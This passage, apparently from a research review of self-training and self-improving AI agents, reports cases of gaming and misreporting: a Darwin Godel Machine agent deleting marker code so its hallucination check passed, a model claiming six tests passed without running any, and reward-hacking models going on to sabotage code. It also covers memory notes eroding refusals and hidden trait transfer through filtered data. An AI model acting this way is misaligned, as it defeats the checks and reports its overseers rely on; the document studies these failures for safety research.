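Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 didn't cause a collapse. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so every attempt got the same reward and there was nothing left to reinforce. The researchers suspect that a model trained on a large collection keeps meeting new problems where it can earn more reward by becoming more consistent, until it gives the same answer to every problem. This may be why TTRL, which trains on small tests, looked stable.

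They tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to find the best moment to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on every test, so a small set was enough.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on all the problems once, and training used those answers from then on. This kept training stable, with about the same accuracy as the changing votes.
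- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes, and it came close to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers.

Early stopping works because it uses answers from outside the model. The other two limit how far the model can influence its own reward. With easy problems, the average reward quickly reached about 0.9 and stayed there, so the model had little to gain from a shortcut and may also have had little left to learn from the votes.

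### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training succeeds before the collapse even though many of the votes are wrong. To explain this, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each update combines a whole batch of problems. In their experiments, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

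Wrong labels therefore matter most when they push the weights in the same direction. Suppose 49 labels in a batch are wrong, and each pushes with a strength of 1. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{49} = 7$. If they all point the same way, they add up to 49. Wilson and colleagues show that, in a very large batch, the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the correct update approaches

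$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the wrong and correct pushes. The terms $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how consistent the direction of each kind of push is across problems. If $\rho_e$ is zero, the misdirection disappears no matter how many labels are wrong.

To test this, they reversed about 20% of the true rewards for one model's attempts. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing rewards at random gave a score of about 1, while reversing them according to response length gave 0.29. When the length rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the score fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Majority votes scored 0.997. Intuitor's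 confidence reward scored lower, at 0.90, presumably because confidence favors the same kind of response on every problem.

This helps explain how a model trained with TTRL could outperform its initial vote. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's votes were wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 updates on other problems, its votes were right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change.

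It also suggests why the collapse on DAPO was so severe. A model that gives the same answer to everything makes the same error on every problem, so the errors don't cancel out across the batch. Wilson's runs may have stopped too early to show a collapse, since they covered 5,120 problems and accuracy on DAPO peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. Even in those short runs, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes as the reward, compared with 84.5% with true answers.

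The two studies disagree about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that votes by the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced a much smaller share of the correct update. Shafayat's team saw no loss of accuracy with fixed labels. The studies used different models and training setups, which may explain the disagreement.

### Learning the answers without the method

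Even a training signal that is always right can reward the wrong kind of learning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on only eight math problems with the true answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 updates, by which time it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorized the answers.

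When Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with Llama's own most common mistakes, its reward in math rose almost as fast as before. The reward measured how well Llama fit the labels, so it could rise even when some of them were wrong.

They also tried votes and confidence as rewards, with 1,024 problems. Vote-based rewards helped only the Qwen model that had already received extra math training. A general Qwen model improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 updates, as it converged on a single output. Confidence rewards led to collapse in every setting.

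Llama could learn from votes after Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it on verified solutions that included the reasoning. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning didn't help. This remedy adds outside information before self-training starts, so the developer still needs a source of good reasoning.

### How notes spread a bad habit

An agent can pick up bad habits even if its weights never change. Suppose customers rate a service agent after each conversation, and the agent stores the highly rated conversations as examples. Customers who get refunds tend to give high ratings, so the agent may start offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended change "misevolution".

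Researchers tested seven leading models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with records of past actions and the ratings they received. In one case, reassurance had earned high ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the records. But the researchers wrote the records to test for this problem, so the result shows how strongly memory can steer a model and gives little evidence of how often agents would collect such memories.

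In another test, Shao and colleagues had an agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test is small, but it suggests that a single misleading success can make an agent less safe.

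Memory can also weaken a model's refusals. An agent based on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and writing down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining 25% or so.

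Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%. A similar instruction lowered the failure rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. This precaution is easy to add, but most of the damage remained in both tests.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked more closely at notes from harmless work. Seven models collected notes while doing ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and the researchers then gave them harmful requests. Every model carried out more of these requests with its notes than without them. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that five of the models carried out in a web browser:

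| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer prompts alone made almost no difference, which makes the control convincing. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from successful tasks describe how to act and finish, but never when to stop. With GPT-4o, retrieving more notes led to more unsafe responses, even though each note was harmless on its own.

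Some of the increase in harm comes from greater competence. In 18 to 39% of the household failures that the researchers examined, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it could carry out a request it would otherwise have failed to complete. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

In *SEABench* (2026), a newer benchmark, agents that had changed themselves failed safety tests in 316 of 720 cases, while unchanged versions failed in none. This suggests that the 720 cases were ones the unchanged agents could already handle. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the changed agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%, and that eight-point gap is a better estimate of the average effect. The changed agents also completed more tasks in nearly every setting, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks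 would have approved of the change.

Removing the notes can reverse much of the damage, as *MemEvoBench* (2026) found with a memory already affected by drift, but the operator has to notice the drift first. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a complete record of updates may not be enough, because the standard for selecting them may have changed too. Text from untrusted sources, such as web pages and emails, can also persist in a memory store and influence later tasks.

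### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Training on self-made problems can also weaken safety. Shao and colleagues found that models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe, with a gradual decline over a run of 200 updates. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. The training data contained nothing openly harmful. Ordinary forgetting could explain the decline, since practice on coding problems doesn't include refusing anything, but a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it.

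Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows their procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt (a standing instruction) that says it loves owls. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any output that refers to owls. A student that starts from the same model, but without the prompt, trains on the remaining output. For comparison, another student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained this way often become more likely to show the teacher's trait or a related one.

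The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing the same starting model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on some unrelated prompts change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs, at learning rate $\eta$ and with squared error, its weights change by

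$$\delta \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's training step can't point away from the teacher's change in weights, whatever the prompts are about. This depends on both models starting from the same weights, because otherwise the same output numbers no longer correspond to the same change. The calculation fits the owl experiment only loosely, because the teacher there got its trait from a prompt and its weights didn't change.

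*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) studied the condition in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student still learned to recognize digits. Apart from the copying, the only link between their training was that both started from the same random weights.

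A model that trains on its own text meets this condition automatically. The text can pass on a trait only if the writer differs from the learner in some way, since a model that trains on a fair sample of its own answers should on average stay the same. Giving the writer notes can create that difference. Off-policy context distillation is almost the same as the owl experiment, with notes in place of the system prompt. A bad note might therefore still influence the learner even if every mention of it is deleted from the writer's attempts. However, a lesson about one supplier's website is a different kind of trait from a lasting preference for owls, and may not spread in the same way.

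Reading the training text won't reveal such a trait, so *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for it in the weights, using a method that doesn't require the developer to know what the trait is. One teacher writes several sets of data, and a separate copy of the same model trains on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change all the copies similarly, while a useful skill should matter more in some sets than in others. Suppose the weights of four copies move by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 in one direction and by 0, 2.0, 0.1 and 1.9 in another. Both average 1.0, but the first direction is more likely to reflect the hidden trait.

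### When cheating spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on one kind of task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, as expected. In separate tests, it also tried to sabotage code it was working on and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. Standard safety training improved its behavior in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

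One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheats, so an invoice agent trained this way would still save the wrong PDF. But the model no longer learns to cheat against its instructions, which may be why the habit doesn't spread to other behavior.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misbehavior in other tests clearly increased when models began to exploit the reward, but not in models that never learned to exploit it. With inoculation prompts, models that exploited the reward scored about the same on those tests as models that had never learned to.

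The researchers also tried to give a model the same permission by training it on documents. Afterward, the model was much more likely to say that exploiting a reward is compatible with good behavior, even when the researchers argued against it, and it viewed its own cheating more favorably. But the documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior. A lesson that works in a prompt therefore may not work the same way when it is trained into a model's weights, even if the model can repeat and defend it.

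## Does any of this amount to recursive self-improvement?

A system improves itself recursively only if it gets better at producing improvements, so a higher test score isn't enough. Some systems now rewrite part of the process that improves them, and in one experiment this seems to have helped. None of them has shown gains that grow from one round to the next.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can improve together as one system, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for more. The definition can therefore apply at three levels:

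| What improves | Example | What would show that gains compound |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | ACE's lessons about AppWorld | An agent with better notes goes on to write more useful ones |
| The method that writes notes or edits weights | SEAL's training in writing self-edits | A better method finds larger improvements to itself |
| The whole research process | An AI company that uses its models to build the next ones | Each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did |

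ACE improves notes, but its procedure for writing them never changes. RSIAgent also improves notes, despite its name. SEAL improves how notes are written, because training makes the model better at writing them. But its second round of training usually added less than its first, and SEAL can't change the reward or training algorithm that the researchers chose.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

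The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for an agent built on a language model. A new search tool might help one model and confuse another, and only a trial will tell. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. (They are not the Zhang and Hu who developed ACE.)

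The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites only the code. In each of 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1, a separate model, reads the record of a task on which the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
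3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favors agents that score well and have few offspring so far. With $\alpha_i$ for an agent's score and $n_i$ for its number of working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

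An agent that scores 50% and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no working offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. This matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of coding tasks: SWE-bench, in which agents fix real Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran three versions of the system, each with a part removed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent from each version.

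| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

In the most useful control, the starting agent makes every change in the search for better coding agents, rather than handing that work to the agents it finds. This control gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so most of the full system's 30-point gain didn't depend on self-modification. The other 11 points, and a similar 10-point difference on Polyglot, suggest that the improved agents were better at making improvements than the original was. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this control.

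A plausible reason for this is that better editing tools help an agent change both other people's software and its own code. The starting agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file. One of its descendants added a tool for replacing a single passage, and many later agents built on that descendant. But an agent can gain this advantage only once, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

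Some of the measured gain comes from choosing the best agent by its score on the same tasks used to compare the agents. That agent solved 38.0% of 50 Polyglot tasks but only 30.7% of the full set. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the control is probably real. However, the paper gives only one score for each control.

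The improvements also transferred unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run gained little more than one percentage point with either of the two Claude models they tried.

DGM can't change its language model, its tests or its rule for choosing parents. Some other systems can change more. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole family of agents is. This measure is closer to the definition of recursive self-improvement than a single agent's test score is, because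 an agent can be good at coding and still produce poor successors.

### Passing a check by removing its evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, though it hadn't run any.

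To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. A perfect score was 2.0. One agent reached 1.67 with honest methods, such as removing invented results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check detected no imitation.

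The instructions had told the agent not to change the markers. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that cheating was more common when they left it visible. But the markers were in code that the agent could edit. A system that can rewrite more of itself is more likely to be able to change something a check depends on.

### A model that edits its own weights

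DGM does not change the model's weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, edited its own weights directly. The model had access to its weights, a set of graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace that blocked ordinary training. It could read its internal activity, change weights with code and compare its answers before and after a change.

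In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, found a direction $u$ in which the two differed, and reduced what one layer wrote in that direction by 5%:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

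Here $W$ is one of the layer's two output matrices, which are tables of weights. If $W$ would have added 10 units along $u$, the edit reduces that to 9.5 and doesn't change what $W$ adds in any other direction. It raised accuracy on 490 new math problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The researchers then added an update gate, which tested each edit on practice problems hidden from the model. After each test, the model decided whether to submit the edit. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best one raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy rose to 63.8%. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. Before that edit, the model had answered one problem by repeating a sentence 549 times.

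According to the abstract, each edit improved on the last, and the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, as shown in the paper's first figure. The Rio Times reports that the three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, and that the first gain was not statistically significant. Even if the gains were unrelated, they would come out in rising order one time in six.

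The original model also made every edit. Gains could compound only if the model that scored 63.8% would find a better edit than its predecessor did. The experiment didn't test this, because that model never edited anything.

The version with two billion weights made no edit. The versions with four and nine billion both added random noise to their own weights. The four-billion version withdrew its edits, while the nine-billion version submitted one that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. A more capable model does seem to be better at editing weights, which is half of what a compounding loop needs. But these models differ enormously in size, and the best edit added 6.6 points. Nothing suggests that a gain that small makes a model noticeably better at editing.

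Fan and colleagues also report that the model repaired a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten part of one matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, along with those in 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have restored it to 55.0%. The diagnosis is impressive, but an intact model did the repair, and it restored an ability that training had already produced.

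The Rio Times also describes a November 2 post by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small, far less capable model. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. This isn't self-improvement, because Astra itself didn't change. Before the edit, the small model had also been repeating itself endlessly, and Astra failed to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely does that.

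Both groups got their gains largely by stopping a model from repeating itself. Like GPT-4o's program for Game of 24, this is a single fix that helps a lot but leaves little to improve in the next round.

### Four nights of editing

Later in November, much the same team published *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent's changes to itself do carry forward. The agent has 27 billion weights and spends its days doing household tasks in a text simulation, such as finding an alarm clock and taking it to a lamp. At night it reads the record of its work and may edit its weights. It starts each night with the weights it had at the end of the previous one, so an improved agent gets the chance to improve itself again.

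The agent kept one edit in four nights. On the second night, it found that in about a third of its steps it had reasoned until it reached the token limit and never acted. It changed one matrix, compared its edits with the unedited version in 13 tests, and kept the final edit after that edit also worked on 256 held-out practice tasks. On new tasks, its completion rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

On the third and fourth nights, the improved agent found nothing worth keeping. Two nights are too few to show that it couldn't improve further, but the experiment produced only one improvement, so it can't show that one improvement leads to another.

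The paper describes the result as recursive self-improvement "by construction" and says that the agent gets further ahead of its unedited self the more it works. Over 48 attempts at a task, it wasted 145 fewer steps in total, or about three fewer per attempt. A steady saving of three steps per attempt would produce the same growing lead without the agent improving any further. The loop's design allows gains to compound, but they didn't compound during the four nights.

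The agent did avoid getting worse, unlike many of the training loops in earlier experiments. One night, after an edit, it completed more tasks in its own small tests but not in the reserved tests, so it withdrew the edit.

### What AI companies report about their own research

An AI company whose models help build their successors can form a much larger loop than any in these experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

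The figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. If Claude did a quarter of the work at the same speed as people, research would be no faster. Even if 26% of a fixed project took no time, the remaining 74% would limit the speedup to about 1.35 times. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, more participation by AI doesn't by itself show a sustained cycle of improvement.

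Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect other evidence that AI is speeding up AI research:

- Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a model can write many that add little.
- In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
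- Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but the models rarely solve complex debugging problems.

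### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

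$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by that of research effort, $g_R$. This assumes that progress has been steady. The other terms are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to more capable models, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

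Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the first term 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. On that scale, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition becomes

$$1\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon_{R,C} > 0.15$$

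Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear boost then and that it now makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is

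$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9% per point, which is well short of 15%. On these numbers, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This is the same pattern as a note-writing system whose gains roughly halve each round. Such feedback speeds up research without making the acceleration sustain itself.

The conclusion is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The fourfold boost is self-reported and probably too high. If the true boost is twofold, the return is only about 4% per point. The fourfold estimate also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

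The estimate could also be too low, because the return may have risen recently and an average over 16 points wouldn't show it. If researchers went from twice to four times their original productivity over the last four points, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

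The threshold depends on equally uncertain estimates. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers AI companies would have to publish to settle the question, such as their spending on running models for research.

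### Why a fast loop might stall

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost from 100 units to 50.5, which makes training about twice as efficient. Making it another 100 times cheaper saves less than half a unit more. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most with steps whose results are easy to check.

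Researchers may also run short of computing power for experiments, or of good data. Some improvements to algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, which need more chips. Human judgment could become the bottleneck as well, if models can carry out experiments but can't tell which ones are worth doing. (Higher revenue could loosen some of these limits by paying for more chips and data, but that loop is slower.)

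Progress could also accelerate only in narrow areas. Models might get much better at optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check. The self-training experiments had a similar limit, since their gains were most dependable where a program could check whether an answer was right.

### How near is it?

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8% chance.

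These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they are about different events. An AI system might build its successor without human help but take as long as people do, or each generation might be harder to improve than the last. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' model shows that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, if models made human researchers productive enough.

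*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers it uncertain whether AI systems will be able to do most of the work of improving their successors, since they still struggle with long, complex tasks. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. DGM's lead over its control fits that description. But the survey finds no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement. The main obstacles it names include the quality of feedback and the lack of independent validation, which also limited the smaller loops that only wrote notes.

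## What can people check in the cycle, and what do the checks achieve?

Someone who runs the invoice agent can check its learning at six points. She can choose the tasks it practices on and supply the correct invoices to compare with its results. She can read the notes it writes and decide whether to use a new note or set of weights. Afterward she can watch how the changed agent behaves and restore an earlier version if it gets worse. A program can do some of this for her, as long as it doesn't rely on the agent's evaluation of itself.

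### Who does what in six systems

Systems described as self-improving still get much of this from outside. *Mistake Notebook Learning* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn groups of similar failures into notes. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on records of successful attempts, then tests whether the model still needs them. (This is not the Yang who developed EntiGraph.) The table compares these two with four other systems.

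| System | Who supplies the tasks | What judges the results | What writes the notes or edits | What approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake Notebook Learning | Public test collections | Known answers, or a language model for agent tasks | The model, or a stronger one | An automatic test |
| Dreaming | Anthropic's customers | Optionally, a separate grader using the customer's criteria | Claude | The customer, or nobody |
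| SEAL | SQuAD's passages | SQuAD's questions and answers, with GPT-4.1 as grader | The model | The score on those questions |
| Component routing | Simulated phone and Android tasks | A program that checks the app | A program, from the agent's attempts | No test; a rule picks notes or weights |
| ENGRAM | Public test collections | Known answers, or the simulated environment | The agent and a stronger teacher | An automatic test |
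| Weight editing by Qwen3.5-27B | Practice problems the researchers chose | Known answers | The model | The model, after an outside test |

People wrote or collected the tasks in every row of the table, and they usually supplied the answers too. Even Absolute Zero, whose model writes its own problems, relies on Python for the answers.

People rarely appear in the last column. Only dreaming lets a person approve each change, and the customer can turn this step off. This may be partly because an answer key can be reused for many rounds once it is written, while each approval takes new work.

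### Testing whether weights can replace notes

An update gate is meant to automate that approval. ENGRAM has several, and the best-tested one runs after training. It determines whether the agent can stop reading its records about a skill, such as choosing the right size and color in an online store.

To enter training, a skill needs either a good enough record from the agent itself or at least two stored successes by the teacher. The second condition lets the agent learn things it can't yet do. (The two stored successes can come from the same demonstration, so this is a low bar.)

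After training, ENGRAM runs two models on examples it had set aside. One is the updated model without its records, and the other is the original model with them. If $A_W$ is the first model's share of correct answers and $A_M$ the second's, the records leave the memory store only when

$$A_W - A_M \ge \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_W > \alpha$$

The margin $\delta$ sets how the updated model's score must compare with the original's, and the floor $\alpha$ sets a minimum score. If $\delta$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 50%, a skill passes when the updated model scores 72% and the original scores 70%. A skill with scores of 60% and 68% fails because the updated model still needs its records, and one with 45% and 38% fails because the updated model hasn't learned the skill well enough.

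Yang and colleagues tried this with 600 records covering five skills on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Three skills passed. Parsing complex questions failed the comparison, and handling questions with several answers fell below the floor. ENGRAM then moved 331 records to an archive that the agent can't search.

The researchers compared this with three other ways of handling the records, using the same trained model on new questions. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

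| Which records leave the memory store | Records left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 71.1 |
| Those for every skill that was in the training data | 13 | 66.8 |
| A random selection | 269 | 67.6 |
| Those for skills that passed the test | 269 | 70.9 |

The random selection is the most useful control because it leaves the same number of records as the gate. The agent scored 3.3 points higher with the gate than with random selection, so the gate identified records the agent could do without. Compared with keeping everything, the gate cut the store to less than half the size with almost no loss of accuracy.

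This result comes from one trained model. The researchers added 584 of the 600 records from official training answers, so the result is weak evidence about notes an agent writes for itself.

Another gate covers skills that still need their records. It puts the new weights into use only if they do better with the records than the original weights do. Removing this gate lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.0 points. The paper lists no margins of error for these drops, but scores fell on all six tests.

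A gate can also be too strict. When ENGRAM trained only on skills the agent had already mastered, scores fell by 1.9 to 4.5 points. On every test, this drop was larger than the one from removing the later gate.

### What a passing score can miss

The test behind a gate can be very small. In one case from an online-store simulation, ENGRAM approved new weights for choosing product options after the model got three out of three actions right. A model that chooses correctly 80% of the time would pass that test about half the time, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

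Small losses can add up over many rounds. Suppose a gate accepts any version that scores no more than one point below the last. After 20 rounds the agent could be 20 points worse, even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this, and ENGRAM uses the original model for its comparison. But its largest experiments updated the weights only once, so they don't show how well the gate would work over many updates. In Kongsilp's simulations, four runs that looked healthy after two weeks had lost most of their gains by day 60.

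A gate also can't detect a problem that its test doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. The tests before release missed some kinds of failure, which employees discovered only when they began to use the model and the failures occurred. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole attempts and then restored limited access.

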